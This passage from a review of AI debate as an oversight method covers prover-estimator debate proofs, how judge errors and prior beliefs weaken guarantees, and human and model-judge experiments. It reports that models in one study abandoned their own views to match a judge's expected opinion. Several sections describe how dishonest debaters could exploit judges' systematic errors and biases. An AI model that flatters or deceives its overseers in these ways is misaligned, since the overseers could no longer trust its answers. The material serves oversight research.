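4. A random draw from these estimates determines which sub-claims count as true, and therefore whether the original claim does. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's first probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the debate continues with that.
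6. After the last split, the human oracle answers the remaining sub-claim, and this answer replaces the random draw.

Suppose Bob gives a claim a 90% chance, but his estimates for its sub-claims imply only 60%. Alice gains an average of 0.3 times the round's weight if she said 90% was too high, and loses the same amount on average if she said it was too low. Bob's reward is always the negative of hers. Alice also gets a small initial reward if a random draw from Bob's first estimate matches her answer.

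The weight of each round grows by a constant factor. A lying Bob can keep his estimates consistent for a while, but eventually he must either switch to the truth and contradict himself, or contradict the oracle. By then the rounds carry enough weight for an honest Alice to recover everything she has lost.

Alice no longer benefits from hiding a flaw that she can't find herself. In the 100-step argument, Bob gives each step a 99% chance of being true. If Alice picks a step and says that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so she gains nothing on average. Bob can also explain why the conclusion is false although each step is probably true. He can say that if the first 99 steps hold, the last one doesn't, whereas independent steps would all hold 37% of the time.

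### Stability

Bob could say exactly the same about a sound argument of 100 steps. Each of his estimates would be off by only 1 percentage point, yet he would be completely wrong about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be *ρ*-stable:

if no sub-claim's probability is off by more than *ε*, the conclusion's probability is off by at most *ρ* × *ε*

*ρ* is 100 for a chain of 100 steps, but it may be only 3 or 4 for an argument with much more evidence than it needs. The protocol multiplies the stakes by *ρ* each round, so the developer has to decide in advance how fragile an argument Alice may use.

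The first version of the theorem, from 2025, contained an error that a July 2026 revision corrected. The original definition limited how far Bob's conditional estimates could be from the truth, so it didn't cover the 100-step example. There, Bob's overall estimate for the last step is off by 1 point, but his estimate given that the first 99 steps hold is off by 100. The corrected definition limits only the errors in his overall estimates, so it covers this kind of trick.

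Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in a debate with *d* levels of sub-claims, Alice can secure an expected reward of at least *ρ*^-(*d* + 1), whatever Bob does, if she has a *ρ*-stable argument and knows the answer to every sub-claim. They also prove that for any strategy Alice adopts, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward to about that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly. If she is right 80% of the time, Bob can limit her to about 80% of that amount.

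Together, these results give the Stackelberg guarantee that, at equilibrium, Alice answers more than 1 - 5*δ* of questions correctly. The small number *δ* limits how often the assumptions fail, how far Bob falls short of his best response and how far training stops from equilibrium. With *δ* = 1%, she is right on more than 95% of questions. This is an average, so she could still be wrong every time on a particular question.

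The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not how to train him. It constructs him by repeatedly correcting his estimates against a fixed strategy for Alice, and these corrections require the right answers. For training in practice, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. Bob's effort also grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims in each split, because he must consider every combination of answers. Ten sub-claims have 1,024 combinations, while 99 have about 6 × 10²⁹.

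Bob must also know roughly what Alice knows, because a much stronger Alice could use arguments that Bob can't defend against. In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a plain-language account by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Irving explained that Alice and Bob should be similar models and that Bob should be able to see Alice's reasoning or context.

### What happens when the oracle is wrong

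These guarantees assume that the oracle's final answer is correct. If it isn't, the high stakes of the last round become a problem. With *ρ* = 4 and four levels, an honest Alice facing an honest Bob earns 1/1,024 per debate. Suppose the last sub-claim is true, Bob says so with certainty, and the judge wrongly rejects it 2% of the time. Alice can then gain an average of 0.02 by saying that Bob's estimate is too high, about 20 times her reward for honesty. She can do this whether or not her original answer was right, so training may teach her the judge's habits long before it teaches her to answer correctly.

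Bob can protect himself by predicting the judge's verdict instead of the truth, which means giving the sub-claim 98%. But the errors may grow as they move up the argument. In the worst case, an error of 2 points becomes 8 points one level up and 32 points two levels up. Independent errors do much less harm, because they largely cancel out in an argument that has more evidence than it needs.

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Charlie Steiner asked about a judge with a consistent bias, such as one who always finds claims with negative sentiment improbable. Because Alice writes the sub-claims and chooses which one to pursue, Steiner thought she could force Bob either to disagree with the judge or to contradict himself. Irving replied that such a bias may spoil the full computation that debate is meant to shorten, even before the protocol is applied.

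Backing each human judgement with many independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote can make an argument more stable. If each piece is wrong 1% of the time, a majority of 11 independent pieces is wrong less than once in a billion. But if all 11 rely on the same flawed source, they are wrong together 1% of the time, and so is the majority. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, a forum post, points out that checking the pieces individually can't reveal this, because each still has an error rate of 1%. Even if the correlation between errors is only 0.01, no amount of evidence is worth more than about 100 independent pieces.

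Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle can't confirm that evidence is independent. They describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety, since an honest Bob can defeat even an unstable false argument. But when a developer uses extra evidence to make an argument stable, the majority vote may settle on a wrong answer if that evidence isn't independent, and Alice can then defend that answer successfully.

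### Barnes's reservation

Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should substantially change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. The original problem was to distinguish sound arguments from obfuscated ones that look the same. Prover-estimator debate rejects both if they are unstable. In her view, it therefore doesn't solve the examples from 2020, and it rules out any proof in which every step must be right. She was commenting on the uncorrected version, but her objection still applies because a chain of 100 steps has a *ρ* of 100 under the new definition too.

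Barnes thought debate might still work if obfuscated arguments are rare in practice, or if honest debaters can usually find a short, stable argument. She thought the debaters in her own experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Debate might also work with a new protocol that could detect when debaters understand an argument well enough to find any flaw in it. In the RSA-2048 example, mathematicians have this understanding of the honest proof, where they can quickly tell whether a lemma is right, but not of the opposing argument, where they can't tell which range contains a factor.

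Irving agreed with her assessment and hoped to see more experiments with people. Barnes wanted the experiments to use well-trained judges and to test whether debate gives the right answer very reliably, rather than whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

### Measuring how fragile an argument is

Li and colleagues handle the same class of stable arguments differently. Alice again splits a claim into sub-claims, but now states whether each is true. Bob either shows that her argument is too sensitive to mistakes, in which case she loses, or picks a sub-claim for her to defend.

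The measure of sensitivity comes from the theory of how many questions an algorithm must ask. A set of Alice's answers is a sensitive block if reversing all of them would change her conclusion. Bob gives each sub-claim *i* a weight *t*ᵢ of at least 0, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that achieves this:

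*ρ* = min Σ *t*ᵢ, where Σ *t*ᵢ over the sub-claims in *B* is at least 1 for every sensitive block *B*

If Alice's conclusion is false, the answers she got wrong form a sensitive block, because correcting them changes the conclusion. Bob picks each sub-claim with probability *t*ᵢ/*ρ*. The weights *t*ᵢ of the wrong answers add up to at least 1, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1/*ρ*.

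For the published papers, this gives roughly the same one-in-four chance as before. Overturning a majority of 66 out of 99 takes 17 changes, so each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17. Overturning a majority of 50 takes one change, so each of the 50 gets a weight of 1.

| Alice's argument | *ρ* | Chance of picking a wrong sub-claim |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | 3.9 | at least 26% |
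| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 50 | at least 2% |
| A proof with 100 steps, all of which must hold | 100 | at least 1% |

A limit of *ρ* = 4 allows the first argument and rejects the other two, even if they are sound.

Bob can also use the weights to decide where to look when some sub-claims matter more than others. Suppose a conclusion holds if a dataset is sound and at least five of nine replications succeeded. Alice says that the dataset is sound and all nine succeeded. The dataset gets a weight of 1 and each replication gets 1/5, so *ρ* is 2.8. Bob picks the dataset 36% of the time and each replication 7% of the time. He therefore has a 36% chance of finding out if the dataset is bad, and the same chance of picking a false sub-claim if Alice has lied about five replications. Choosing among the ten sub-claims at random would reveal a bad dataset only 10% of the time.

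In their revised paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that an argument is *ρ*-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most *ρ*. The *ε*-robust computations that Chen, Kalai and Xi studied are a special case, with a *ρ* of at most about 1/*ε*.

### The protocol and its limit

Bob picks a sub-claim, Alice has to defend it by splitting it further, and the debate ends after *d* levels. The oracle then answers the last sub-claim, and Alice wins if its answer matches hers. If her current claim is false, Bob has at least a 1/*ρ* chance of picking a false sub-claim next. He therefore catches a false original claim with probability at least *ρ*^-*d*.

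In the earlier example with 96 million final sub-claims, four levels with *ρ* = 4 give Bob at least a 1 in 256 chance of catching a lie. Repeating the debate about 770 times would raise that chance to 95%. Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, and doesn't need to know which ones are false. In the 2018 protocol, he had to locate the mistake.

Honest play is dominant on each individual question, while prover-estimator debate gives a guarantee only on average. An honest Alice with a suitable argument wins every debate, and an honest Bob will almost certainly catch a false claim if the debate is repeated enough times.

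Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it learns about human judgement only by asking questions. If every split has a sensitivity of at least *ρ*, a judge who asks *m* questions can improve the chance of telling a true claim from some false one by at most *m* × *ρ*^-*d*. In the example above, being right 95% of the time takes at least 231 questions. The limit holds even if the judge sees the whole argument and has an honest Bob to help.

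The proof uses a sensitive block that the judge is unlikely to ask about. Reversing the answers in that block changes the conclusion, but the judge probably won't notice. Regrouping the steps of a fragile argument doesn't help either. If 100 steps are split into ten groups of ten, *ρ* is 10 at each of the two levels, so the chance of finding a single error is 1 in 100, the same as when checking one step at random.

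The lower bound also assumes that the final questions are all different. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could analyse human judgement like computer code, but a weaker assumption about human judgement might allow better protocols. Making more use of Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice might also help.

### When judge errors outnumber real catches

The guarantee that an honest Alice always wins depends on an oracle that makes no mistakes. Suppose instead that the judge is wrong about the last sub-claim with probability *e*, whether that sub-claim is true or false. An honest proposer then loses with probability *e*. If Bob reaches a false sub-claim with probability *c* = *ρ*^-*d*, a dishonest proposer loses with probability

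*c* × (1 - *e*) + (1 - *c*) × *e* = *e* + *c* × (1 - 2*e*)

Honesty's advantage is therefore *c* × (1 - 2*e*), where (1 - 2*e*) is the same factor as in the earlier payoff model. Each additional level divides this advantage by *ρ*. The table uses *ρ* = 4 and *e* = 2%. The last two columns give the approximate number of debates needed to identify a dishonest proposer with 95% reliability.

| Levels | Bob reaches a false sub-claim | Honest proposer loses | Dishonest proposer loses | Debates needed, perfect judge | Debates needed, 2% errors |
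|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 2% | 26% | 11 | 17 |
| 2 | 6.3% | 2% | 8% | 47 | 130 |
| 3 | 1.6% | 2% | 3.5% | 190 | 1,300 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 2% | 2.4% | 770 | 16,000 |

From the third level on, a dishonest proposer loses more often because the judge wrongly rejects a true sub-claim than because Bob finds a false one. Each further level then multiplies the number of debates by more than 10, and eventually by 16, compared with 4 for a perfect judge.

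If the errors are random, asking more people about the last sub-claim is an efficient way to reduce them. A majority of five people is wrong less than 0.01% of the time. With four levels, about 770 debates judged by five people each would be enough, which is roughly 3,900 judgements instead of 16,000.

People may have to judge more than the last sub-claim. Li and colleagues assume people can easily verify that each set of sub-claims settles the claim above it, and Alice loses if a split fails this test. With four levels, an honest Alice would have to pass four such checks as well as the judgment of the last sub-claim. If each of the five goes wrong 2% of the time, she loses 9.6% of her debates.

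Systematic errors are more dangerous because Bob, the critic, can steer the debate towards them. Under the rules, an honest Bob picks sub-claims at random with the calculated probabilities, but a Bob who wants to win may ignore this. The proof can handle such a Bob only because a perfect oracle would agree with an honest Alice on every sub-claim. If people consistently misjudged one in a million of the 96 million final sub-claims, Bob would have about 96 to choose from. If he could steer the debate to one of them, he would win every time, even against a true claim, and Alice, the proposer, would have no reason to be right.

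The developer could prevent this by drawing the sub-claims itself instead of having Bob do it. The probabilities depend only on the structure of Alice's argument, so Bob's opinion isn't needed. An honest proposer would then lose only when the draw landed on a sub-claim that people misjudge.

Alice could still exploit systematic errors by choosing sub-claims that people wrongly accept. How hard this is depends on the kind of argument the rules allow. If she has to claim support from 66 of 99 sub-claims at every level, each false claim needs at least 17 false sub-claims below it. After four levels, she needs at least 83,521 false sub-claims, and she is safe only if people would accept all of them. But a claim that depends on all four of its sub-claims also has a *ρ* of 4. With that kind of claim, she needs only one false sub-claim at each level, and a single consistent mistake by the judge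 can protect her lie.

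## Judges with prior beliefs

Judges often have an opinion before the debate begins. If that opinion is wrong, an honest debater has to overcome both the opinion and the opponent, and may lose even when the judge weighs every argument correctly.

### Starting from the wrong probabilities

Kovařík and Carey sketch a simple model of a judge with prior beliefs in feature debate. The judge updates correctly on every feature the debaters reveal but starts with the wrong probabilities for the possible worlds.

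This bias affects only the judge's assumptions about unrevealed features. An honest debater with enough arguments to reveal every relevant feature can therefore still bring the judge to the true value, unless the judge's prior rules that value out completely.

With fewer arguments, the bias can make rare failures common. Suppose each bit in the earlier ten-bit example has a 99% chance of being 1. The claim that all ten are 1 is then true about 90% of the time. After seeing four 1s, an unbiased judge would consider the claim 94% likely. A judge who thinks each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 would still put it at 1/64, so the debate goes badly wrong about 90% of the time.

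The bias is harder to remove when evidence makes an answer more likely without settling it. In Kovařík and Carey's log-odds model, the judge's starting belief is one term in a sum, and it stays there however many arguments follow. The same rule in ordinary odds is:

odds after the debate = odds before the debate × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A judge who is 90% sure that a true claim is false gives odds of 9 to 1 against it, so the likelihood ratio has to exceed nine before the judge favours the claim. One piece of evidence with a ratio of three leaves this judge 75% sure that the claim is false. A second, independent piece of the same strength brings the judge to 50%, and a third makes the judge favour the claim. A judge who started at even odds would have favoured it after the first piece.

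| Initial confidence in the falsehood | Likelihood ratio must exceed | Pieces of evidence needed, with a ratio of 3 each |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 1 |
| 90% | 9 | 3 |
| 99% | 99 | 5 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 7 |

These are net figures, because a piece of evidence for the falsehood cancels an equally strong piece for the truth. A long debate can change even a very confident judge's mind if the evidence keeps favouring the truth, but a short one may not.

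More evidence doesn't help if the judge is also wrong about what the evidence means. Suppose the judge believes that a health agency usually says the opposite of the truth. Each agency statement supporting a true claim then makes the judge more confident that the claim is false, so a longer debate makes the judge's error worse.

### Choosing the judge's side

A debater who can choose its answer may prefer to agree with the judge. In the log-odds model, both debaters do best by stating the probability that the judge will end up believing. If the judge starts out 90% sure of a falsehood and the debaters' evidence favours the truth by a factor of three, both do best by giving the truth a probability of 25%. They would give it 75% if the judge were unbiased.

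A win-or-lose verdict can create the same incentive. Suppose the judge starts out believing a falsehood on some questions, and the evidence can overturn that belief on 40% of them, but the debaters can't predict which. The truth then wins 40% of the time on these questions, so *p* in the earlier payoff model is 0.4 and lying is the dominant strategy. A proposer that always repeats the judge's opinion is right as often as the judge was before the debate.

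*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) tests whether language models choose sides in this way. The researchers asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash about 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, such as whether a scientist should keep working on an invention that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They repeated and reworded the questions, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. Each model then had to persuade a judge and could choose which side to argue. The researchers described the judge as someone likely to disagree with the model's own view. For example, a model that put duty above revenge faced a judge who favoured vigilante justice.

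When given a description of the judge, all four models often abandoned their own view for the one they expected the judge to hold. They rarely did so without the description, and the difference was significant in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001). The two OpenAI models switched sides more often in debate, while Claude and Gemini switched more often in consultancy, so the prospect of an opponent doesn't reliably discourage a model from siding with the judge.

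The models switched sides without any training to win. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had instructions to be objective and never took on the described personality, so the experiment can't show whether switching sides won more debates.

Carro and colleagues also had the models argue both sides of each question. All four models were more persuasive when defending their own view. The researchers take this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. These questions have no agreed answer, so "lying" here means arguing against one's own view.

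Another explanation is the judge's own opinions. When the debaters wrote their arguments simultaneously, Haiku chose the same side of a given question roughly 85% of the time, regardless of which models were arguing. Carro and colleagues conclude that Haiku's prior beliefs probably played a substantial part. If models trained on similar data have similar opinions, a model that defends its own view will usually be defending the judge's view too.

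Ratings of the arguments fit this explanation. GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's own view and one against it. It usually rated the argument against the model's view as clearer, more relevant and better supported. The side with the better-rated arguments therefore tended to lose, as one might expect if the judge decides partly by the conclusion. But GPT-5-chat rated single arguments while Haiku judged whole debates, so the two may have applied different criteria. Carro and colleagues suggest that models may produce more elaborate arguments when defending a position they reject, as people sometimes do when lying.

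Speaking order also affected who won. In some debates, the second debater could read the first one's argument before replying and had the last word. In five of the six model pairings, the second debater won significantly more than half of the 290 debates. If the order is random, this advantage acts as random noise, because neither debater can plan on having it.

### Debates about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested people with opposing beliefs on questions with known answers. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. Participants first said whether a claim, such as "Pregnant women with coronavirus are at an increased risk of severe illness", was true. They then read three rounds of debate or consultancy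 by GPT-4o, during which they could ask questions, and answered again.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Debate's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

The last column shows debate's lead over consultancy, not how much judges learned from debate. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. Its lead was larger among mainstream judges mainly because consultancy lowered their accuracy. The 4.7-point lead among sceptics isn't statistically significant (p = 0.2), and neither is the difference between the two groups' leads (p = 0.13).

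Most of the harm from consultancy came when the single adviser argued against a judge's correct answer. These advisers changed the minds of 61% of mainstream judges and 39% of sceptics. Advisers who argued against a wrong answer changed judges' minds 75% of the time across both groups.

Confident judges were harder to correct, as the odds model predicts. Among judges who started with the wrong answer, debate corrected 62% of those with low confidence, 50% of those with moderate confidence and 33% of those with high confidence.

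The comparison between debate and consultancy isn't entirely fair. All 68 participants did the consultancies first, and Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges therefore had more practice and were more carefully selected. Before reading the arguments, they were only 2 points more accurate, which suggests they didn't know much more about the claims, but they may have been better at evaluating arguments.

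The study is also a weak test of judges with false beliefs. Sceptics started out almost as accurate as mainstream judges, so their general outlook did little to mislead them about these claims.

Rahman and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o as the judge, giving it the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of the human participants. With these personas, it judged 78.5% of debates correctly when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't. Without a persona, it judged 69.8% correctly, about the same as the human participants. Knowing the persona may have made little difference because the debaters could adapt their arguments to it but couldn't choose their side.

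The personas made GPT-4o more accurate but did not make its verdicts on debates more like those of the people it was imitating. It agreed with their verdicts 66% of the time with a persona and 68% without one. Two judges with accuracies of 70% and 78.5% would agree about 61% of the time even if their errors were unrelated. A developer who trained debaters against such a judge would therefore learn little about how the debaters would exploit real people's beliefs.

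### What people knew and what debate added

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), a later study, gave judges false beliefs that were more relevant to the questions. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments. One statement in each pair was true, and the other fitted a common misconception. For example, the true statement in one pair was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that the government had funded research into such flights and found them unviable. Someone who thinks that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably doubt the true statement.

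Each person first chose between two general statements about the topic, then between the two specific ones. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and answered the specific question again. Asking it before and after separates what people already knew from what the debate added.

Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% among 92 people (p = 0.028). About 21% switched from the false statement to the true one, and 4% switched the other way. Among 80 people in a consultancy instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

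With debate, judges who held the correct general belief improved from 61.7% to 70.2% accuracy, and those who held the false belief improved from 20.0% to 44.4%. Neither change is statistically significant by itself. Some of debate's gain could have come from confusion, since judges who started below 50% would have improved just by guessing. Guessing can't explain the improvement among judges with the correct belief, who started above 50%.

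In another version, people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered beforehand. This may mean that debate corrected their underlying belief, but the result isn't significantly better than chance.

These results also show how a debater could gain by adapting to the judge. A debater who always argued for the true statement would have persuaded 53 of the 92 people (58%). One who knew each person's general belief and argued for the statement that fitted it would have persuaded 58 (63%), but would have argued for the true statement only 51% of the time. The extra wins come from the 45 people whose belief fitted the false statement. Of these, 25 chose the false statement and 20 chose the true one, so this advantage might disappear in a larger sample.

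In the experiment, the debaters had fixed sides and didn't know what the judges believed. Hiding the judges' beliefs during training would help if they vary from judge to judge, because a debater couldn't tell which view to agree with. It wouldn't help much with a misconception that most people share, since a debater could guess it.

### Model judges with induced beliefs

In the 2026 study, Carro and colleagues also tested model judges, first with no assigned belief and then with a system prompt that assigned them the correct or the false general belief. The table shows their accuracy before and after debate.

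| Judge | No assigned belief | Correct belief | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |

When judges had no assigned belief, debate significantly improved accuracy only for GPT-5.2 (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4 was right less often after reading the debates than before, though the drop narrowly missed significance (p = 0.068). A developer who measured only Claude's final accuracy might have concluded that debate worked well with it, since 79% is far better than the 58% that people achieved.

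Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may help most when the debaters are moderately more capable than the judge, and that Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters in capability. They didn't vary this gap directly, so the explanation is tentative.

Debate hardly changed GPT-5.2's overall accuracy when it was assigned beliefs, because it became much more accurate when its belief was correct and much less accurate when its belief was false. In the odds model, the same evidence moves every judge in the same direction, whatever they believed at the start. This was roughly true of people, since those with correct beliefs and those with false beliefs both moved towards the truth. GPT-5.2 seems instead to have interpreted the arguments in light of its assigned belief. Claude Sonnet 4's results were similar to GPT-5.2's but weaker, and its changes could be due to chance.

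A judge that starts with a false belief can reward the honest side less after a debate than before it, which weakens the incentive to argue for the truth. When GPT-5.2 held a false belief, a debater arguing for the true statement would have won only 5.6% of the time. When Claude held a false belief, consultancy, in which a single adviser addresses the judge, worked better than debate and raised Claude's accuracy from 11% to 21%.

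However, the prompt told the models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. GPT-5.2 may have been playing an assigned role rather than reasoning from a belief, so a model that acquired a misconception in training might behave differently.

Even without an assigned belief, two smaller open models chose whichever argument came first about 70% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B was right in 83% of debates when the argument for the true statement came first and 42% when it came second. For Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 68% and 27%. Haiku, by contrast, favored the second speaker. Claude Sonnet 4, tested with assigned beliefs, showed no significant preference for either position.

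Presenting each debate in both orders treats the debaters equally but doesn't make the judge more accurate. Averaged over the two orders, debate lowered Gemma's accuracy from 72.3% to 47.5%, so a debater with Gemma as the judge would have had no reason to argue for the truth.

### Panels and confidence

A panel of judges could help if its members have different misconceptions. Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted their votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to the votes of confident people raised the second figure to 65.3%.

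Voting didn't reliably correct a shared misconception, though. When most of a group held the false general belief, the majority was right only 41.7% of the time after the debate, compared with 83.3% when most held the correct one.

Discussing the debate did not improve accuracy further. In separate sessions, people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% after the debate to 62.2% after the discussion, while their confidence kept rising.

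The majority verdict of panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 was right 49.0% of the time after the debate, but forcing the panels to reach a consensus lowered this to 44.0%. Members tended to give in to the majority whether or not it was right. Discussion without forced agreement raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in more varied panels, which had seven judges with different personas, drawn at random from five models. The experiment changed the models and the personas together, so it can't show which of the two helped.

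Confidence was a useful sign of accuracy in people but a poor one in models. Among people who were at least 75% confident after a debate, 74% were right, compared with 61% of people overall. Model judges on the panels were about 10 points more confident when their verdict agreed with their assigned belief, but only 3.5 points more confident when it was correct. Models with a false belief were less confident when they answered correctly than when they answered incorrectly, so giving more weight to their confident verdicts would favour debaters who argued for the falsehood.

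## How accurately people and models judge debates

Most debate experiments use debaters that haven't been trained to win and a judge that never changes. They show how much the judge rewards being right before any training, but not what debaters would learn from the judge's errors. In most of them, the researchers give one debater the right answer to defend and the other a wrong one. If the judge picks the right answer with probability *A*, a debater wins with probability *A* when defending the right answer and 1 - *A* when defending the wrong one. Defending the right answer therefore raises a debater's chance of winning by 2*A* - 1, which is 68 percentage points at 84% accuracy and zero at 50%.

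### Early experiments with people

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reported the first results, which were discouraging. Fourteen freelance writers argued for right and wrong answers to questions about science-fiction stories. The questions came from QuALITY, a dataset that many later debate experiments also used. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with up to three short quotations. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds to choose an answer and could consult the whole story, which was about 5,000 words long.

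Workers who saw the quotations did better than those who had only the story. Adding the arguments did not improve their results further. In a follow-up survey, a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments, but this did not affect their accuracy.

The two arguments didn't respond to each other, which might explain the failure. Later that year, the same group added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They selected the 16 best judges from a pilot, gave them five minutes per judgement and let them abstain. The table shows the judges' answers after the rebuttal round.

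| Incentive to abstain when unsure | What judges saw besides the story | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Quotations | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Weak | Quotations and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Strong | Quotations | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Strong | Quotations and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

None of the differences between judges with and without arguments is statistically significant. If the arguments had any effect, they added a few confident mistakes when judges had little reason to abstain. Bad writing probably doesn't explain these results, since reviewers rated the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average.

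### Hiding the story from the judge

Judges in these experiments could look things up for themselves. In the 2023 study that introduced consultancy, Michael and colleagues instead showed judges only what the debaters wrote and the passages they quoted, which a tool verified as genuine. Of the 19 participants, 12 belonged to New York University's debate team. Judges were correct 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04), although an average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story.

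Michael and colleagues also worked out why judges went wrong. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. An opposing debater largely removes this error by quoting whatever the other side has left out. The mistakes that remained in debates had different causes:

- In 46% of them, the honest debater overlooked or misused important evidence.
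- In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater.
- In 33%, the judge stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after changing sides.

The categories overlap, and each set of percentages describes only about 25 wrong verdicts. Still, some of these errors look easy to reduce. For example, requiring at least one more round after the judge changes sides would give the other debater a chance to respond.

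Consultancy also made judges overconfident. Judges stated probabilities and lost points for confident mistakes, with a small deduction for each extra round. Judges of consultancies were right three times out of four, yet their average score was lower than if they had said 50% and stopped at once. Judges of debates scored higher than that, though they too were overconfident when they said they were more than 90% sure. These judges almost never had an opinion beforehand, unlike those in Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 experiment.

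When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 lied so poorly as a consultant that debate had little deception to correct. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one, but human consultants fooled judges 40% of the time when they argued for the wrong answer.

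### More persuasive debaters

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of hidden stories, but got better performance from models by having GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and submit the one that another copy rated most persuasive. The judges were people or models.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | With access to the story |
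|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | about 93% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |

The model judge did poorly in consultancy because it was gullible. Michael said in his 2024 talk that it believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Given its accuracy of 54%, this implies that it accepted roughly 94% of right answers and 86% of wrong ones. Arguing for the right answer therefore raised a consultant's chance of being believed by only about 8 percentage points, compared with 52 for a debater.

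Khan and colleagues then compared debaters of different strengths, using several models and different amounts of selection. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. Consultants improved more at defending wrong answers, perhaps because ordinary chatbot training had left them bad at arguing for falsehoods, which gave them more room to improve.

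The model judges systematically favoured longer arguments and answers in a particular position, and they sometimes accepted quotations that the tool had marked as unverified. GPT-4-Turbo could reverse its verdict when the two answers swapped places and still report more than 98% confidence. To counter the length and position biases, Khan and colleagues limited the length of arguments and presented each debate in both orders.

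Some of the remaining error was random. Taking the majority of three verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo removed 19% of its mistakes in debates. More votes did not help further, which suggests that most of the other mistakes were systematic. In consultancy, voting slightly reduced accuracy.

Human judges' errors were easier to correct for than models' errors. People tended to be underconfident, so their confidence was a useful filter. Discarding every verdict below 75% confidence kept 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference. When judges got a debate wrong, it was usually because the honest debater made a weak case, often by choosing poor quotations.

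### Why hiding the text makes debate look better

A judge who hasn't read the story learns something from almost every genuine quotation. Two opposing debaters search the story for passages that help their side, so the judge sees a selection of the relevant evidence. Some of debate's advantage in these experiments must come from this search rather than from any improvement in how the judge weighs arguments.

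Khan and colleagues tested how removing parts of the debate affected the judge. GPT-4-Turbo judged most accurately when it saw only quotations, less accurately when it saw both quotations and arguments, and least accurately when it saw only arguments. So the arguments made it easier to defend a wrong answer. Parrish and colleagues had found much the same with people, who benefited from the quotations but not from the arguments.

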